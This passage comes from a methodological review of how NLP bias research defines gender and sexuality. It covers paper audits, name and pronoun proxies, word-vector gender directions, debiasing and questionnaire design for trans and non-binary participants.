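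| Devinney and colleagues, first round | 126 papers on gender bias, collected in 2020 | 69 (55%) | 118 (94%) binary |
| Devinney and colleagues, second round | 50 papers on gender bias from 2020 and 2021 | 26 (52%) | 41 (82%) binary |
| *Beyond the binary* | 107 speech technology papers on sex or gender, 2013 to 2023 | 79 (74%) | 92 (86%) binary |
| Ghosh and Wilson | 189 papers on AI bias, 2014 to January 2025, of which 151 covered gender | Not counted | 138 of the 151 (91%) binary |
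| Hobbs | 55 papers on sexuality bias, collected in 2025 | 41 (75%) | 10 (18%) covered only homosexuality, or only homosexuality and heterosexuality |

The two audit rounds by Devinney and colleagues are the best evidence of change. The share of papers labelled "binary" fell by 12 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance alone. However, the researchers took the first set mostly from the bibliography of an earlier survey and drew the second at random from keyword search results, so some of the fall may come from the change of method. The first-round figure also makes the field look slightly better than it was, because seven of the eight papers not labelled "binary" were too vague to classify. In the second round, the auditors counted nine papers as including more than two genders, at least in theory, but more than half of these had trouble doing so in practice, for instance because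 they had too little data from non-binary people.

The share of papers that never defined gender hardly changed. Readers could work out the meaning from the methods in most of these papers, but not in seven from the first round and two from the second.

Cao and Daumé sampled more broadly, including papers on grammar and on guessing authors' genders as well as papers on bias. They also looked separately at 22 papers on coreference resolution, where confusing a pronoun with a person's gender does direct harm. Of the 18 that dealt with both gender in language and gender in society, only one distinguished between them. One of 14 considered neopronouns or the singular "they" for a specific person, and all 14 whose position could be determined treated gender as unchangeable. Two of the papers with binary assumptions were Daumé's own. In samples this small, a single paper shifts the result by five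 to seven percentage points, so the figures are good evidence of a strong tendency but not of its exact size.

According to Cao and Daumé, researchers who assume that gender cannot change usually build the assumption into their methods rather than state it, for example by collecting years of someone's posts and labelling all of them with the person's current gender.

*Beyond the binary* covers papers from Interspeech, a conference on speech technology, so its figures may not hold for research on written text. It reports results by year and finds the beginnings of an improvement in 2023, although most papers still left gender undefined or treated it as binary.

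There is little evidence for the years since then. Ghosh and Wilson cover papers up to January 2025 but do not break their figures down by year, so the ten-year total could hide a recent improvement. They also screened only the first 250 search results for two of the four venues. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2023 to 2026 alone.

A more recent survey, by Weber and colleagues (2026), includes papers from a major 2025 NLP conference but does not count definitions. It covers 86 papers that explicitly engage with queer people and leaves out those that merely list sexuality among other demographic traits. Every paper specifically about queerness relied on a list of identities, although one would expect researchers in this area to take more care over categories than the field as a whole. Weber and colleagues worry that such lists fix the meaning of words that keep changing.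 "Transvestite", for example, was once an inoffensive or clinical term but has since picked up negative associations.

Hobbs audited 55 papers on sexuality bias. Thirty-eight left sexuality "underspecified", meaning that readers had to infer the definition from the methods, and another three gave too little information even to infer one. Six considered only homosexuality and heterosexuality, and four considered only homosexuality. Hobbs reports these ten papers as 23.6% of the total, but ten out of 55 is 18.2%. The reported figure would match 13 papers, the count if the three that also included bisexuality are added.

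The field does better at including a range of sexual identities than at defining its terms. About half the papers (27) considered more than three sexual identities, and 16 included asexual or aromantic people, who feel little or no sexual or romantic attraction. But all 55 aimed to measure sexuality bias, so the audit cannot show how many gender bias studies ignore sexual minorities.

### Mistakes that follow from vague categories

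Hobbs collected examples of papers that misclassify gender identities as sexual orientations. One paper calls "non-binary" a sexual orientation, although it discusses gender bias elsewhere, where the term would have fit better. A table in another paper lists "transgender" in the row for sexual orientation, two lines below a row for gender.

Classifying trans and non-binary people under sexual orientation could be a simple mistake, but Hobbs sees a pattern. Researchers often represent gender with word lists such as "woman", "sister" and "husband", which have no obvious place for trans or non-binary people. Moving them to sexual orientation keeps gender binary. Devinney and colleagues had earlier noticed that papers giving race or religion several categories still treated gender as binary.

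Classifying trans people under sexual orientation instead of gender distorts both bias scores. The gender score omits trans people, and the sexual orientation score mixes prejudice against gay people with prejudice against trans people, many of whom are straight.

Even when a study includes trans people in its gender categories, it can leave them out of the ones they belong to. *Beyond the binary* cites a speech paper that describes its participants as 34 male, 35 female and 17 transgender, which means that a trans woman in the study is not counted as a woman. If the researchers needed to compare trans and cisgender speakers, they could have recorded each person's gender and whether they were trans as separate variables.

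"Queer" poses a different problem because it can describe someone's gender, their sexual orientation or both. Hobbs quotes Costa-jussà and colleagues, who dropped the word from their list as "an outlier" for this reason. A biased response to "queer" can't be assigned to one trait, but without the word the test cannot detect hostility to a term that many people use for themselves. The researchers could have kept "queer" and reported its results separately. Hobbs also accepts a single "LGBTQ+" category in some studies, provided their conclusions are equally general.

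Some studies leave out heterosexuality instead. Jiang and Vosoughi tested how toxicity software scored various identity words. Hobbs observes that their words covered Black and white people, and men and women, but included terms for homosexuality and none for heterosexuality. Linguists call an identity "unmarked" when people assume it unless told otherwise. A study that leaves heterosexuality unmarked in this way has no results for straight people to compare directly with its results for gay people.

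Adding the missing words does not fully solve the problem. People seldom write "I am a straight man", so toxicity software is trained on few such sentences and may score them unreliably. Hobbs takes this point from Blodgett and colleagues, who also criticised CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of paired sentences for detecting bias. One of its pairs swaps "lesbians" for "white", and so compares a sexual orientation with a race. Researchers can avoid such errors by writing down the comparison group for each category before writing test sentences.

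A definition can also set the number of categories without anyone noticing. Devinney and colleagues quote a 2019 review of the field that defines gender bias as preference or prejudice "toward one gender over the other". The phrase "the other" implies that there are only two genders, although the review also recommends that future work consider non-binary genders. "Toward people of one gender over people of another" would have avoided this limit.

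### Recording sex, gender identity or both

Whether a study should record sex, gender or perceived gender (what other people take someone's gender to be) depends on what might cause the bias.

| What the study asks | What it needs to record |
|---|---|
| Does speech software make more errors on high voices than on low ones? | Pitch |
| Does a chatbot treat users differently when they mention their gender? | The gender the user states |
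| Do readers rate a text differently depending on who they think wrote it? | The gender that readers attribute to the writer |
| Does a model's picture of the workforce match official statistics? | The category in the statistics |

Sex is only a rough guide to a person's voice, even though voice looks like a clear case for recording sex. People who go through testosterone-driven puberty tend to develop longer, thicker vocal cords and deeper voices. *Beyond the binary* points out that this group includes most cisgender men, many trans men, many non-binary people and some trans women. If pitch causes the software's errors, researchers can measure pitch directly.

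In the last row, the statistics determine the categories, as in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. That paper uses the official figures only as a reference point and does not claim that models should match them.

Researchers who recruit people must decide whether to ask about sex, gender identity or both, a choice that became a political argument in Britain. In February 2024 the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, commissioned Alice Sullivan, a professor at University College London, to examine how public bodies and researchers collect such data. Sullivan's *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender* appeared in March 2025. She recommended collecting separate data on sex and gender identity, according to Scottish Legal News' *Review recommends collection of data on both sex and gender identity*. The BBC's *Public data should not conflate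 sex and gender, review says* reports that she also said all research commissioned by government should collect data on sex by default.

Sullivan argues that data on sex have become vague. According to the summary in Times Higher Education's *‘Widespread loss’ of sex data in gender question confusion*, data collectors began replacing the word "sex" with "gender" in the 1990s, and the meaning of their questions became unstable. Published statistics rarely explain how they define sex. Some statistics that present sex as binary include people who chose an option such as "other". The review calls the result a "widespread loss of data".

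Much of this diagnosis should be uncontroversial among critics of binary gender. Larson and Devinney et al. also complain that researchers use the word "gender" without defining it, leaving readers to guess what it means. Separate questions can also help research on trans people, because a survey that asks only "Male or female?" does not identify them.

Collecting participants' sex by default in every study conflicts with Larson's second guideline, that researchers should not ask unless they need the answer. It also puts trans participants' privacy at risk, because anyone with access to a dataset that records both sex at birth and gender identity can pick them out by looking for answers that differ. Removing names may not protect them in a small sample.

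The campaign group TransActual's *Statement on the Sullivan Review* quotes a description of similar policies as "an unjustifiable invasion of people's privacy". Keyne Walker, the group's strategy director, told Personnel Today that the measures would make data on sex and gender "far less reliable", citing the experience of people working in the field but no figures. This could plausibly happen because, as *Beyond the binary* warns, people may avoid a study that makes them choose between two options, which would leave the researchers with a less varied sample. In the University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026), researchers warned that the proposals could lower the quality of research, erode academic freedom and threaten trans people's rights.

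Other criticisms concern the review's origins. Trans Safety Network (2025) recalls that Donelan announced it as a response to "the slow creep of wokeism" in science. In the TransActual statement, the data researcher Kevin Guyan calls it a hangover from that campaign and objects that "gender critical" researchers carried it out. ("Gender critical" people hold that sex is immutable and should take priority over gender identity in law and policy.) These origins are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but they don't show that the point about undefined questions is wrong. The recommendations also went well beyond research, which helps to explain the strength of the reaction. The BBC reports that Sullivan wanted police forces to stop allowing changes to sex markers on their national computer.

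Britain has no settled standard for data on sex and gender identity. The Government Analysis Function's *Developing sex and gender identity harmonised standards* describes an early phase of consultation that included seven roundtables for the government departments that collect and publish these data.

In most language research, it is best to ask participants about sex only when the research question depends on it, and to ask about gender identity separately if that matters too. A study of invented sentences has no participants, so neither question applies.

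Word choice also matters. Cao and Daumé use "male" and "female" for gender because they consider the usual split between sex words and gender words contestable. Devinney and colleagues recommend "men", "women" and "non-binary people" for people, and "masculine" and "feminine" for words. Either system can work if authors explain it, but the second is safer in a study that also records sex.

### A worked definition

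Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot's relationship advice depends on the couple's genders. They write short messages in which a narrator describes a quarrel about money and asks whether to end the relationship. Each message gives the narrator's and the partner's gender.

The researchers' question is about gender, so they need to measure it. They do not need to measure sex, because the people in the messages are invented and nothing in the messages describes their bodies. They do not need to measure sexual orientation either. A woman with a girlfriend might be lesbian or bisexual, and the message doesn't show which.

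*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* provides a useful model. Its authors follow the Sex and Gender Equity in Research guidelines, which ask researchers to define both terms. They define gender as the social category that a model attributes to a hypothetical writer on the basis of stereotypes, and they make no claims about sex. They also explain their vocabulary, using "girl" and "boy" because the test material imitates children's writing. The researchers studying relationship advice state the gender themselves instead of asking the model to guess it, so their definition has to be different:

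"Gender" means the gender given in a message for the narrator or the partner: woman, man or non-binary person. The study collects no data on sex and draws no conclusions about it. No message mentions whether anyone is trans, so the results do not show how the chatbot treats people who say they are. "Same-gender couple" means two women or two men, and "different-gender couple" means a woman and a man. The study reports separately on couples that include a non-binary person. It does not assign a sexual orientation to anyone.

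With three gender options for each person, there are nine combinations of narrator and partner. Four involve only women and men, and the other five include at least one non-binary person. The researchers report those five separately because "non-binary" covers many genders. Two non-binary people may have different genders, so calling them a "same-gender couple" would be a guess.

A definition also helps the researchers know what to check once they have data. In an earlier study of news articles, Devinney and colleagues planned a category for genders other than men and women, but found that it contained mostly groups of men and women together and hardly any non-binary people. They found the problem early enough to collect more text from another source. The researchers in the imagined study could likewise read a sample of the chatbot's replies. If it keeps calling the non-binary partner "she",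 the replies may really be advice about a woman.

A study of real messages from an advice forum would have to define "gender" differently, as the gender that writers state for themselves and their partners in their own words. The researchers would have to explain how they grouped those words, and they would leave a partner's gender blank if the writer said only "my partner".

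## Choosing what will stand for gender: names, pronouns, word pairs

Most texts and author lists do not state anyone's gender, so even researchers who define gender clearly need a proxy, something observable to use in its place. Of the 176 papers that Devinney and colleagues audited, 52 used pronouns, 46 used lists of gendered words, 35 used matched pairs such as "king" and "queen", and 29 used first names. A few used profile photos, and some combined several proxies.

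Researchers mostly use names, photos and writing style to label people, and pronouns, word lists and word pairs to label text. Wrong labels on words distort measurements, while those on people can misgender them.

### First names

Software that infers gender from a first name looks up the name in a large collection of records and returns the more common label. One tool labels "Sally" female with a probability of 0.984, because 98.4% of the Sallys in its sources are female. Researchers usually choose a minimum probability and mark everyone below it as "unknown".

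These tools offer only "male" and "female", so they cannot label a non-binary person correctly. In *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2025) compared name-based labels with survey answers from computer science professors in the United States. Overall accuracy was high because the labels were right for almost all the women and men, but they were wrong for all 15 non-binary respondents.

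Names can mislead about the gender of women and men too. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, note that Andrea and Nicola are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Many Chinese names lose any link with gender when written in Roman letters. Trans people often change their names, and in one survey half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed theirs chose a gender-neutral name.

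When a name doesn't clearly indicate gender, researchers commonly either assign the more likely gender or exclude the person, and both cause errors. If 60% of people called Miaoran are women, labelling every Miaoran a woman is wrong for the other 40%. Excluding people changes who is in the study. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025) left out authors with the 60 most common Chinese and Korean surnames because its tool performed poorly on their first names.

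Stricter thresholds exclude more people. In *Entering the Elite, But Remaining Outside Its Core?* (2026), a study of gender inequality in citations, a minimum probability of 0.90 left about a quarter of 465,707 scientists unclassified, and 0.99 left out 38%. Women made up about 21% of the classified scientists at both thresholds, which suggests that the choice of threshold had little effect on this result, but both figures omit scientists whose names fall below 0.90.

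Mislabeling individuals can skew totals even when the error rate is the same for men and women. Suppose a field has 800 men and 200 women, and a tool mislabels 5% of each group. It labels 190 of the women and 40 of the men as women, so the field appears to be 23% women instead of 20%. Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates, but they can learn those only by asking a comparable group of people their gender. Gautam and colleagues point out that error rates from today's English-language social scientists are a poor guide to users in India or to American authors from another century. Such corrections also leave out non-binary people, because the tool has no label for them.

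Critics disagree about whether names are ever good enough for studying groups. Devinney and colleagues see some advantages, since researchers can pick names that Americans strongly associate with Black women or white women of one generation, and so study race and gender together with less risk of misgendering an individual. Gautam and colleagues accept studies of what a language model associates with the name "Marius", but find it only marginally acceptable to draw conclusions about gender bias from invented people with gendered names. They reject drawing conclusions about real people from names alone, even about a whole field.

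One way to avoid the dispute is to study the names themselves. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* does this because a first name is often the only clue to gender that a scholar has when citing a stranger. It scores each name on a scale from feminine to masculine and finds that only unambiguously masculine names receive more citations than their share of publications would predict. The authors accept the limitation that this result concerns names and not directly the people who have them. The scale still runs between two genders, because it comes from counts of male and female people in the database Wikidata. A name in the middle is one that both men and women have, so its position gives no information about non-binary people.

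Researchers who assign gender labels based on people's names can at least describe those labels accurately. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026), which labelled 92.5% of 17,772 authorships, calls its labels "name-based classifications" and says they are not observations of anyone's gender identity.

### Profile photos

Researchers sometimes turn to photos when a name doesn't indicate gender. *Gender Differences in Research Topic and Method Convergence among Collaborating Scholars* (2026) used manual web searches to find profile images and other clues to the gender of scholars with gender-neutral or East Asian names.

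A photo shows gender expression at most, and non-binary people have no particular look. Student coders in the study by Barnes and colleagues could choose "Non-Binary / Uncertain" for a professor's photo, but they recognised only 3 of the 15 non-binary respondents. Yet when two coders labelled the same 283 professors, they agreed about gender in all but one case. Larson wants researchers to publish agreement between coders, among other figures. It is useful, but here it shows only that the coders shared the same impressions, which could be wrong.

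Software that labels photos has the problems Keyes described, and on social media it has another, because many people use a profile picture that does not show their face.

Photos are a sound proxy when a study is about impressions. For example, researchers studying whether readers rate an article differently after seeing a photo of its author can reasonably ask coders what gender they take the author to be.

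### Writing style and grammar

Automatic gender inference from text usually starts with authors whose gender the researchers think they know. Software learns which words or spellings each group uses more and labels new authors from these patterns. The starting labels are often guesses too. In *Characterizing Non-binary French*, Flesch and Burnett (2025) describe Twitter studies in which annotators judged users' gender from their pictures, usernames and profile descriptions. Flesch and Burnett ask how an annotator could know that someone who has not stated a gender is not non-binary.

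These systems make non-binary authors invisible, which Flesch and Burnett consider a form of bias in itself. This is a representational harm, and it can become an allocative one if a company uses inferred gender to decide who sees a beneficial offer. It also gives social scientists a false picture of who takes part in online discussions. The errors also affect sexual minorities. Flesch and Burnett cite a survey of 109 Twitter users in which 19% said the company's software had misgendered them. This had happened more often to gay and bisexual men than to straight men.

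French might seem to offer a better method because its grammar often requires writers to indicate their own gender. A man normally writes "je suis intelligent" ("I am smart") and a woman "je suis intelligente". In a 2013 study, software that searched for such phrases identified writers' gender more accurately than machine learning did. To test whether the approach could extend beyond two genders, Flesch and Burnett collected 18,662 texts from 398 accounts whose owners had explicitly called themselves non-binary.

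The writers followed three main patterns. Some used neutral forms or forms that combine masculine and feminine, such as "français.e", some kept to one grammatical gender, and others switched between masculine and feminine. A system that relied on grammar would therefore mistake some of them for men or women. Flesch and Burnett concluded that relying on the form with a full stop to identify non-binary authors would also lead to misgendering. The form had looked promising, but it was largely limited to one platform.

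They are also unsure whether anyone should build a non-binary version of such a system. Better data could support campaigns for policy reform and reduce misclassification, but a hostile government could use the same software to find and persecute people. The corpus is easier to defend than the software, because researchers start with what people said about themselves and then examine how they write.

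### Pronouns

Pronouns are easy to find in English text, and Devinney and colleagues consider them one of the better proxies for gender, particularly when a study includes more than "he" and "she". But non-binary people who use "he" or "she" are counted as men or women, and Dev and colleagues add that the same person may accept "she" at work and use "they" elsewhere.

Searching for other pronouns produces different errors. The March 2021 English Wikipedia contained about 4.9 million uses of "they", many of them plural, and only 4,500 of "xe". Dev and colleagues inspected the uses of "xe" and found that most referred to an organisation called Xe. A study that relied on the word count alone would have counted thousands of these as mentions of non-binary people.

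Tests designed to include non-binary people can also rely too heavily on pronouns. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) gives language models a text containing the sentence "Xe cried loudly and often" and asks them to choose the gender of a character called Alex. The expected answer is non-binary, but in one example a model answered male. The researchers took this as a sign that the name had outweighed the pronoun, which is plausible. But the scoring treats a neopronoun as proof of a non-binary identity, although a pronoun does not establish anyone's gender. It would be safer to ask which pronoun to use for Alex in the next sentence.

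A pronoun is a defensible proxy for gender when the study's conclusion is about the pronoun. For example, the finding that software made more errors on sentences with "she" than with "he" holds whatever the genders of the people in those sentences.

### Word lists and word pairs

Researchers can use a word list to assign gender to text by counting words such as "mother" or "waitress". This works well for words whose dictionary meaning includes gender, but many lists also include body parts and diseases. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018) has two lists of words it presents as gendered "by definition", and Devinney and colleagues found "uterus", "penis", "testosterone" and "ovarian cancer" in them. Several later papers reused these lists. Researchers who use them would count a sentence about a trans man's ovarian cancer as one about a woman.

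Using word pairs also assumes that the two words differ only in gender. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) had a program search word vectors for pairs that differed in roughly the same way as "she" and "he". Ten crowd workers then judged each of 150 pairs. At least half the workers rated 29 pairs as stereotypes, including "sewing" and "carpentry". At least half rated 72 as appropriate, including "queen" and "king" but also "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer".

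Ovarian cancer and prostate cancer do not form a pair in the way that "queen" and "king" do, because they affect different organs and so differ in far more than the patient's gender. Nor does either disease fit only one pronoun, since a trans man may have ovaries and a trans woman may have a prostate. This research aimed to remove stereotypes from word vectors while keeping associations that are true by definition. Once researchers approve the pair, the method preserves the link between "she" and ovarian cancer as one of those definitional associations.

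Swapping words in sentences can lead to a similar mistake. One of the audited papers calls "he gave birth", the swapped version of "she gave birth", "meaningless". If researchers delete the sentence for that reason, a test built from their data cannot show whether software can handle a father who gave birth. Some swaps do produce false statements, such as calling Queen Elizabeth II a king, which would misgender a real person. But a rule that nobody named Elizabeth can be a king would be wrong about a character in *Pirates of the Caribbean*.

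Some pairs also differ in tone or in their other meanings. "Spinster" is an insult, unlike "bachelor", which is also part of the name of a university degree. If a system treats the two words differently, gender may not be the reason. "Beard", which one paper wanted to keep as a masculine association, can also mean a woman whom a gay man dates to hide his sexuality.

Word pairs are easiest to defend when the two words are similar in everything but gender and the study makes claims only about women and men. "Sister" and "brother" meet the first condition reasonably well. Words for organs and diseases belong in a separate list about bodies, if the study needs them at all.

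### How the gender direction builds in two categories

Word pairs also provide the raw material for one of the field's standard measures. Word vectors place words with similar uses close together, and subtracting one vector from another gives the direction from one word to the other. The simplest gender direction, g, is the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", scaled to a length of 1:

g = (he − she) / |he − she|

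A word's score is its projection on that direction:

score(w) = w · g

The dot means to multiply the matching numbers in the two vectors and add the results. If every word vector also has a length of 1, scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the word is closer to "he", and a negative one means it is closer to "she". Bolukbasi and colleagues subtract in the other order, which only reverses the signs.

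Their vectors have 300 numbers each, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose the first number reflects the difference between "he" and "she", and the second reflects how much a word has to do with people. Let "he" be (0.6, 0.8) and "she" be (−0.6, 0.8). Subtracting "she" from "he" gives (1.2, 0), and dividing by its length of 1.2 gives g = (1, 0). Each word's score is then its first number. The vectors below are invented for illustration.

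| Word | Vector | Score | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.28, 0.96) | −0.28 | The training text links nurses with women |
| they | (0, 1) | 0 | People use the word for anyone |
| gravel | (0, −1) | 0 | The word has nothing to do with gender |
| xe | (0.06, −1.00) | 0.06 | The word is too rare for the software to learn its use |

"They" and "gravel" are as far apart as two vectors of this length can be, but both have the same score because projection discards the second number. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell whether a word was neutral, a non-binary pronoun or an irrelevant noun. This kind of embedding also gives "they" a single vector for all its uses, so the score is the same whether the word refers to a crowd, a stranger of unknown gender or a particular non-binary person.

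Values near zero are also ambiguous in real embeddings, even when they measure direct similarity between words rather than projection on a gender line. Dev and colleagues measured how similar various words were to the names of occupations, on a scale from −1 to 1. "Man" and "doctor" scored 0.81, while "nonbinary" and "doctor" scored 0.04. The low score more likely means that the training text had too few uses of "nonbinary" for the software to learn much about the word than that the software had learned no stereotypes.

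Bolukbasi and colleagues made the direction more reliable by combining ten pairs, including "woman" and "man" and "daughter" and "son", and finding the single line that best fits their differences. They then defined direct bias as an average over a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

Here |N| is the number of words, cos(w, g) is the score, and c sets how strictly the measure treats small biases. With c = 1, the measure is the average size of the scores, which came to 0.08 for 327 occupations. If every occupation scored zero, the measure would show no bias, no matter how badly the embedding represented "xe".

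The researchers checked their pairs by asking crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition. For 92% of the words, the vector was closer to the pronoun, "she" or "he", that matched the workers' judgement. But the check used only the 50 most common female suggestions and the 50 most common male ones, so it could not have revealed a problem with any other gender.

### Removing the direction, or adding more

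The standard way to "debias" a neutral word is to subtract its projection on the gender direction and rescale the remainder to length 1. In the example, "nurse" becomes (0, 1), the same as "they". Real vectors have hundreds of other dimensions, which can still encode gender. In 2019 Gonen and Goldberg found that after this treatment "nurse" remained close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

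Calado uses that finding in a broader argument that debiasing methods keep a binary structure even when they reduce the measured bias. The methods treat the relation between genders as symmetrical and reduce bias to a single score, as if it varied only in amount. Such a score misses differences in meaning. For example, associating "delicate" with women could suggest subtlety or sickliness, and only some of these meanings are demeaning.

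This is a good criticism of the measure, but it does not explain every failure. Gonen and Goldberg showed that information about gender is spread over many dimensions, so removing one direction would probably fail even if researchers had started with five genders. Calado focuses on binary thinking in general, leaves non-binary identities to future work, and does not recommend abandoning binaries altogether. One method Calado favours adds phrases such as "the pretty doctor" to training data, mixing a feminine stereotype with a masculine one.

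Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote their method for sets of any size and for spaces with more than one dimension, so the limit to two categories comes from the words that researchers supply. Dev and colleagues calculated one gender space from words such as "he" and "woman", another from pronouns such as "they" and "xe", and a third from both sets together. The combined space was closer to the first (cosine distance 1.48) than to the second (1.93), and they interpreted this as showing that it was still mainly binary.

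Those figures may support the opposite conclusion. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine, so the cosines are −0.48 and −0.93. If each space is a single line, the choice of its positive end is arbitrary, so a cosine close to −1 means that two lines nearly coincide. The combined line is then closer to the one from the non-binary pronouns. Dev and colleagues' other suggestion, that the combined space mostly reflects how common the words are, is consistent with either reading. "They" is common and "xir" is very rare, so the biggest difference within the list of non-binary pronouns may have little to do with gender. Adding words to the calculation does not help much if the embedding represents them poorly.

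Some newer work uses several directions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026), a study of search software, calculates separate directions between male and female, male and neutral, and female and neutral versions of documents. Neutral text therefore no longer has to be the midpoint between masculine and feminine, but a neutral document is not necessarily about a non-binary person.

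Two-way comparisons remain in use. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a method for pushing a language model from a "source" gender to a "target" gender, and counts a success when words for the target become more probable than words for the source. The method succeeded 99.2% of the time by this measure. The measure compares only those two sets of words, so it would not detect a change in how often the model produced others.

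### Reasons for keeping binary proxies

Researchers who use binary proxies often do so to keep their results comparable with earlier work. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) sets the cut-offs for its name tools by checking them against a 2012 list of NLP authors' genders. A shared benchmark makes tools easier to compare, but this one has only two labels, so a tool that correctly identified someone as non-binary would be marked wrong. According to Gautam and colleagues, the list also misgenders some scientists and includes some under names they no longer use. Researchers can preserve comparability better by reporting the old measure alongside a broader one and correcting or dropping labels known to be wrong.

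Experimental control is a stronger reason for testing only "he" and "she". If a sentence changes only from "he" to "she", gender is the obvious explanation for any change in the output. Replacing "she is" with "they are" also changes the verb, and models often treat "they" as plural. In two papers audited by Devinney and colleagues, researchers tried adding singular "they" but could not analyse the results in the same way as those for "he" and "she". "Xe" poses another problem because it is rare. These are good reasons to analyse the additional pronouns separately, but not to omit them, since people who use those pronouns will meet the same difficulties in real software. Even comparing "he" with "she" mixes gender with frequency, since Wikipedia uses "he" about three times as often.

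Missing gender labels are the hardest problem to solve. *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science* (2026) defends inferring gender from names as a practical way to study aggregate patterns when nobody has collected self-reported data. *Researcher Population Pyramids* (2025) assigned a gender to 14.7 million authors in 58 countries and acknowledged that its categories were binary. No research team could survey that many people, and without such studies there would be less evidence about inequality between women and men.

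Researchers who cannot ask everyone their gender can survey a sample to estimate how often their name-based labels are wrong. Barnes and colleagues did this and found that their labels were correct for almost all women and men but for none of the non-binary professors. Researchers can also publish totals instead of a label for each person, and call the groups "authors with names common among women" and "authors with names common among men". These steps make a name-based comparison of women and men more defensible, but they still don't provide a count of non-binary authors.

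## Recruiting participants and handling small groups

Researchers who can reach the people in a study can ask them their gender instead of guessing it from names. Those people may have written the texts, annotated them, answered a survey or advised on what to test. A badly written question can still misgender them, and even with a good one, researchers may find only a handful of non-binary people in a large sample.

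### How to ask about gender and orientation

The questionnaire that Dev and colleagues used to survey 19 non-binary people is a good model. Respondents could select one or more of ten genders, say they were questioning, decline to answer or write in something else. They could also give several answers to the question about sexual orientation. A separate question covered whether they were trans, and respondents could use a text box to describe themselves in their own words if the options did not fit.

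The 19 respondents gave 41 answers to the gender question. Fourteen ticked "non-binary", six "agender" and six "genderqueer", and a few ticked "woman" or "man". A form that allowed only one answer per person would have lost more than half of these answers. Twelve respondents said they were trans, two said they were not, four were questioning and one declined to answer. Researchers who counted every non-binary person as trans would therefore have misclassified at least two respondents.

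The survey in *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) had no separate question about being trans. Instead, its list of genders included "transgender" and "cisgender" alongside "woman" and "man". About 20% of respondents chose "transgender" and 18% chose "cisgender", so nobody can tell whether the remaining respondents, at least 62%, were trans.

Large population surveys often use a two-step method, which asks for the sex recorded at birth and then for current gender. *Trump Administration Actions to Curb Data Collection*, a brief from the health policy organisation KFF, calls this a recommended best practice because it identifies trans men and women who describe themselves simply as men and women. The US National Crime Victimization Survey added a third question asking people to clarify when their two answers differed.

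Checking matters because even a low error rate can distort the data on a small group. Suppose a survey of 100,000 people includes 270 who are non-binary. If one in every 1,000 of the others ticks "non-binary" by mistake, those roughly 100 people will make up more than a quarter of everyone recorded as non-binary.

When a study does not need anyone's sex at birth, asking "Are you transgender?" collects less sensitive information, although it misses people who have changed gender and do not call themselves trans. A short questionnaire for a language study could look like this:

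| Question | Possible answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What is your gender? Choose all that apply. | Woman; man; non-binary; another gender (please write in); prefer not to say | Some people have more than one answer |
| Are you transgender? | Yes; no; not sure; prefer not to say | A trans woman can answer "woman" above and "yes" here |
| What is your sexual orientation? Choose all that apply. | Straight; gay or lesbian; bisexual; asexual; queer; another orientation (please write in); not sure; prefer not to say | Someone can be both asexual and lesbian |

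Researchers should drop any question that their study does not need, following Larson's second guideline.

A "prefer not to say" option protects people's privacy and gives those who reject such categories altogether an honest answer. It also means that each question has its own total, which researchers should report. Felkner and colleagues report 295 participants, but their gender percentages only fit a total of 186. Participants could skip questions, and more than a third apparently skipped the gender question.

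### What people say about language technology

Few researchers ask queer people for their views, even in papers about them. In work on hate speech and toxicity, which affects queer users directly, only 3 of the 15 papers that Weber and colleagues surveyed involved them. Researchers more often rely on identity terms, pronouns and automatic scores than on users' opinions.

Dev and colleagues recruited their respondents through social media and mailing lists. Respondents tried software for coreference resolution, translation and named entity recognition, which marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They then said whether they could think of undesirable outcomes for non-binary people. Of the 19 respondents, 16 could for coreference resolution, 16 for named entity recognition and 17 for translation. Translation also ranked worst of the three for severity of harm.

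Respondents' examples were often specific enough to turn into tests. Some non-binary people choose a single letter as a first name, and the software did not recognise it as a person's name. One respondent worried that an employer's system might reject a job application for "not having a name". Another imagined a lease that automatically referred to the tenant as "he" or "she", so that someone who uses "they" would have to sign an incorrect document or go without housing. The translation software turned a French sentence about a woman marrying her wife into "she and his wife got married yesterday", an error that affects sexual minorities whether or not they are non-binary.

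Most of the respondents lived in North America or Western Europe. Dev and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether their questions worked. Because they asked what could go wrong, the answers describe possible failures, not how often they happen.

Felkner and colleagues built a test for language models from a survey that asked English-speaking LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes about their gender, their orientation or the combination of the two had harmed them. They took 182 phrases from the answers, such as "are sinful", and put them into pairs of sentences that differ only in the group named. The test checks whether a model gives the phrase a higher probability after "LGBTQ people" than after "heterosexual people". Earlier tests of this kind used stereotypes from crowd workers in the general public. The people in this survey knew the stereotypes first-hand, but the sample had too few older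 people, too few Black, Latino and Native American people, and hardly anyone from the Global South.

Stereotypes also differ between countries. For *WinoQueer-NL*, Beuk and Spanakis (2026) translated the test into Dutch and asked 43 Dutch-speaking LGBTQ+ people whether they recognised the stereotypes. They kept 145 of 171 phrases and added 22 that respondents suggested, including the beliefs that queer people have blue hair and constantly change their pronouns.

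A phrase needed a "yes" from only 30% of those who had a definite opinion, so some phrases were kept although most respondents did not find them relevant. Between six and nine people judged each phrase, so one person's answer could decide whether it was kept. Nobody except the person who suggested a new phrase rated its relevance.

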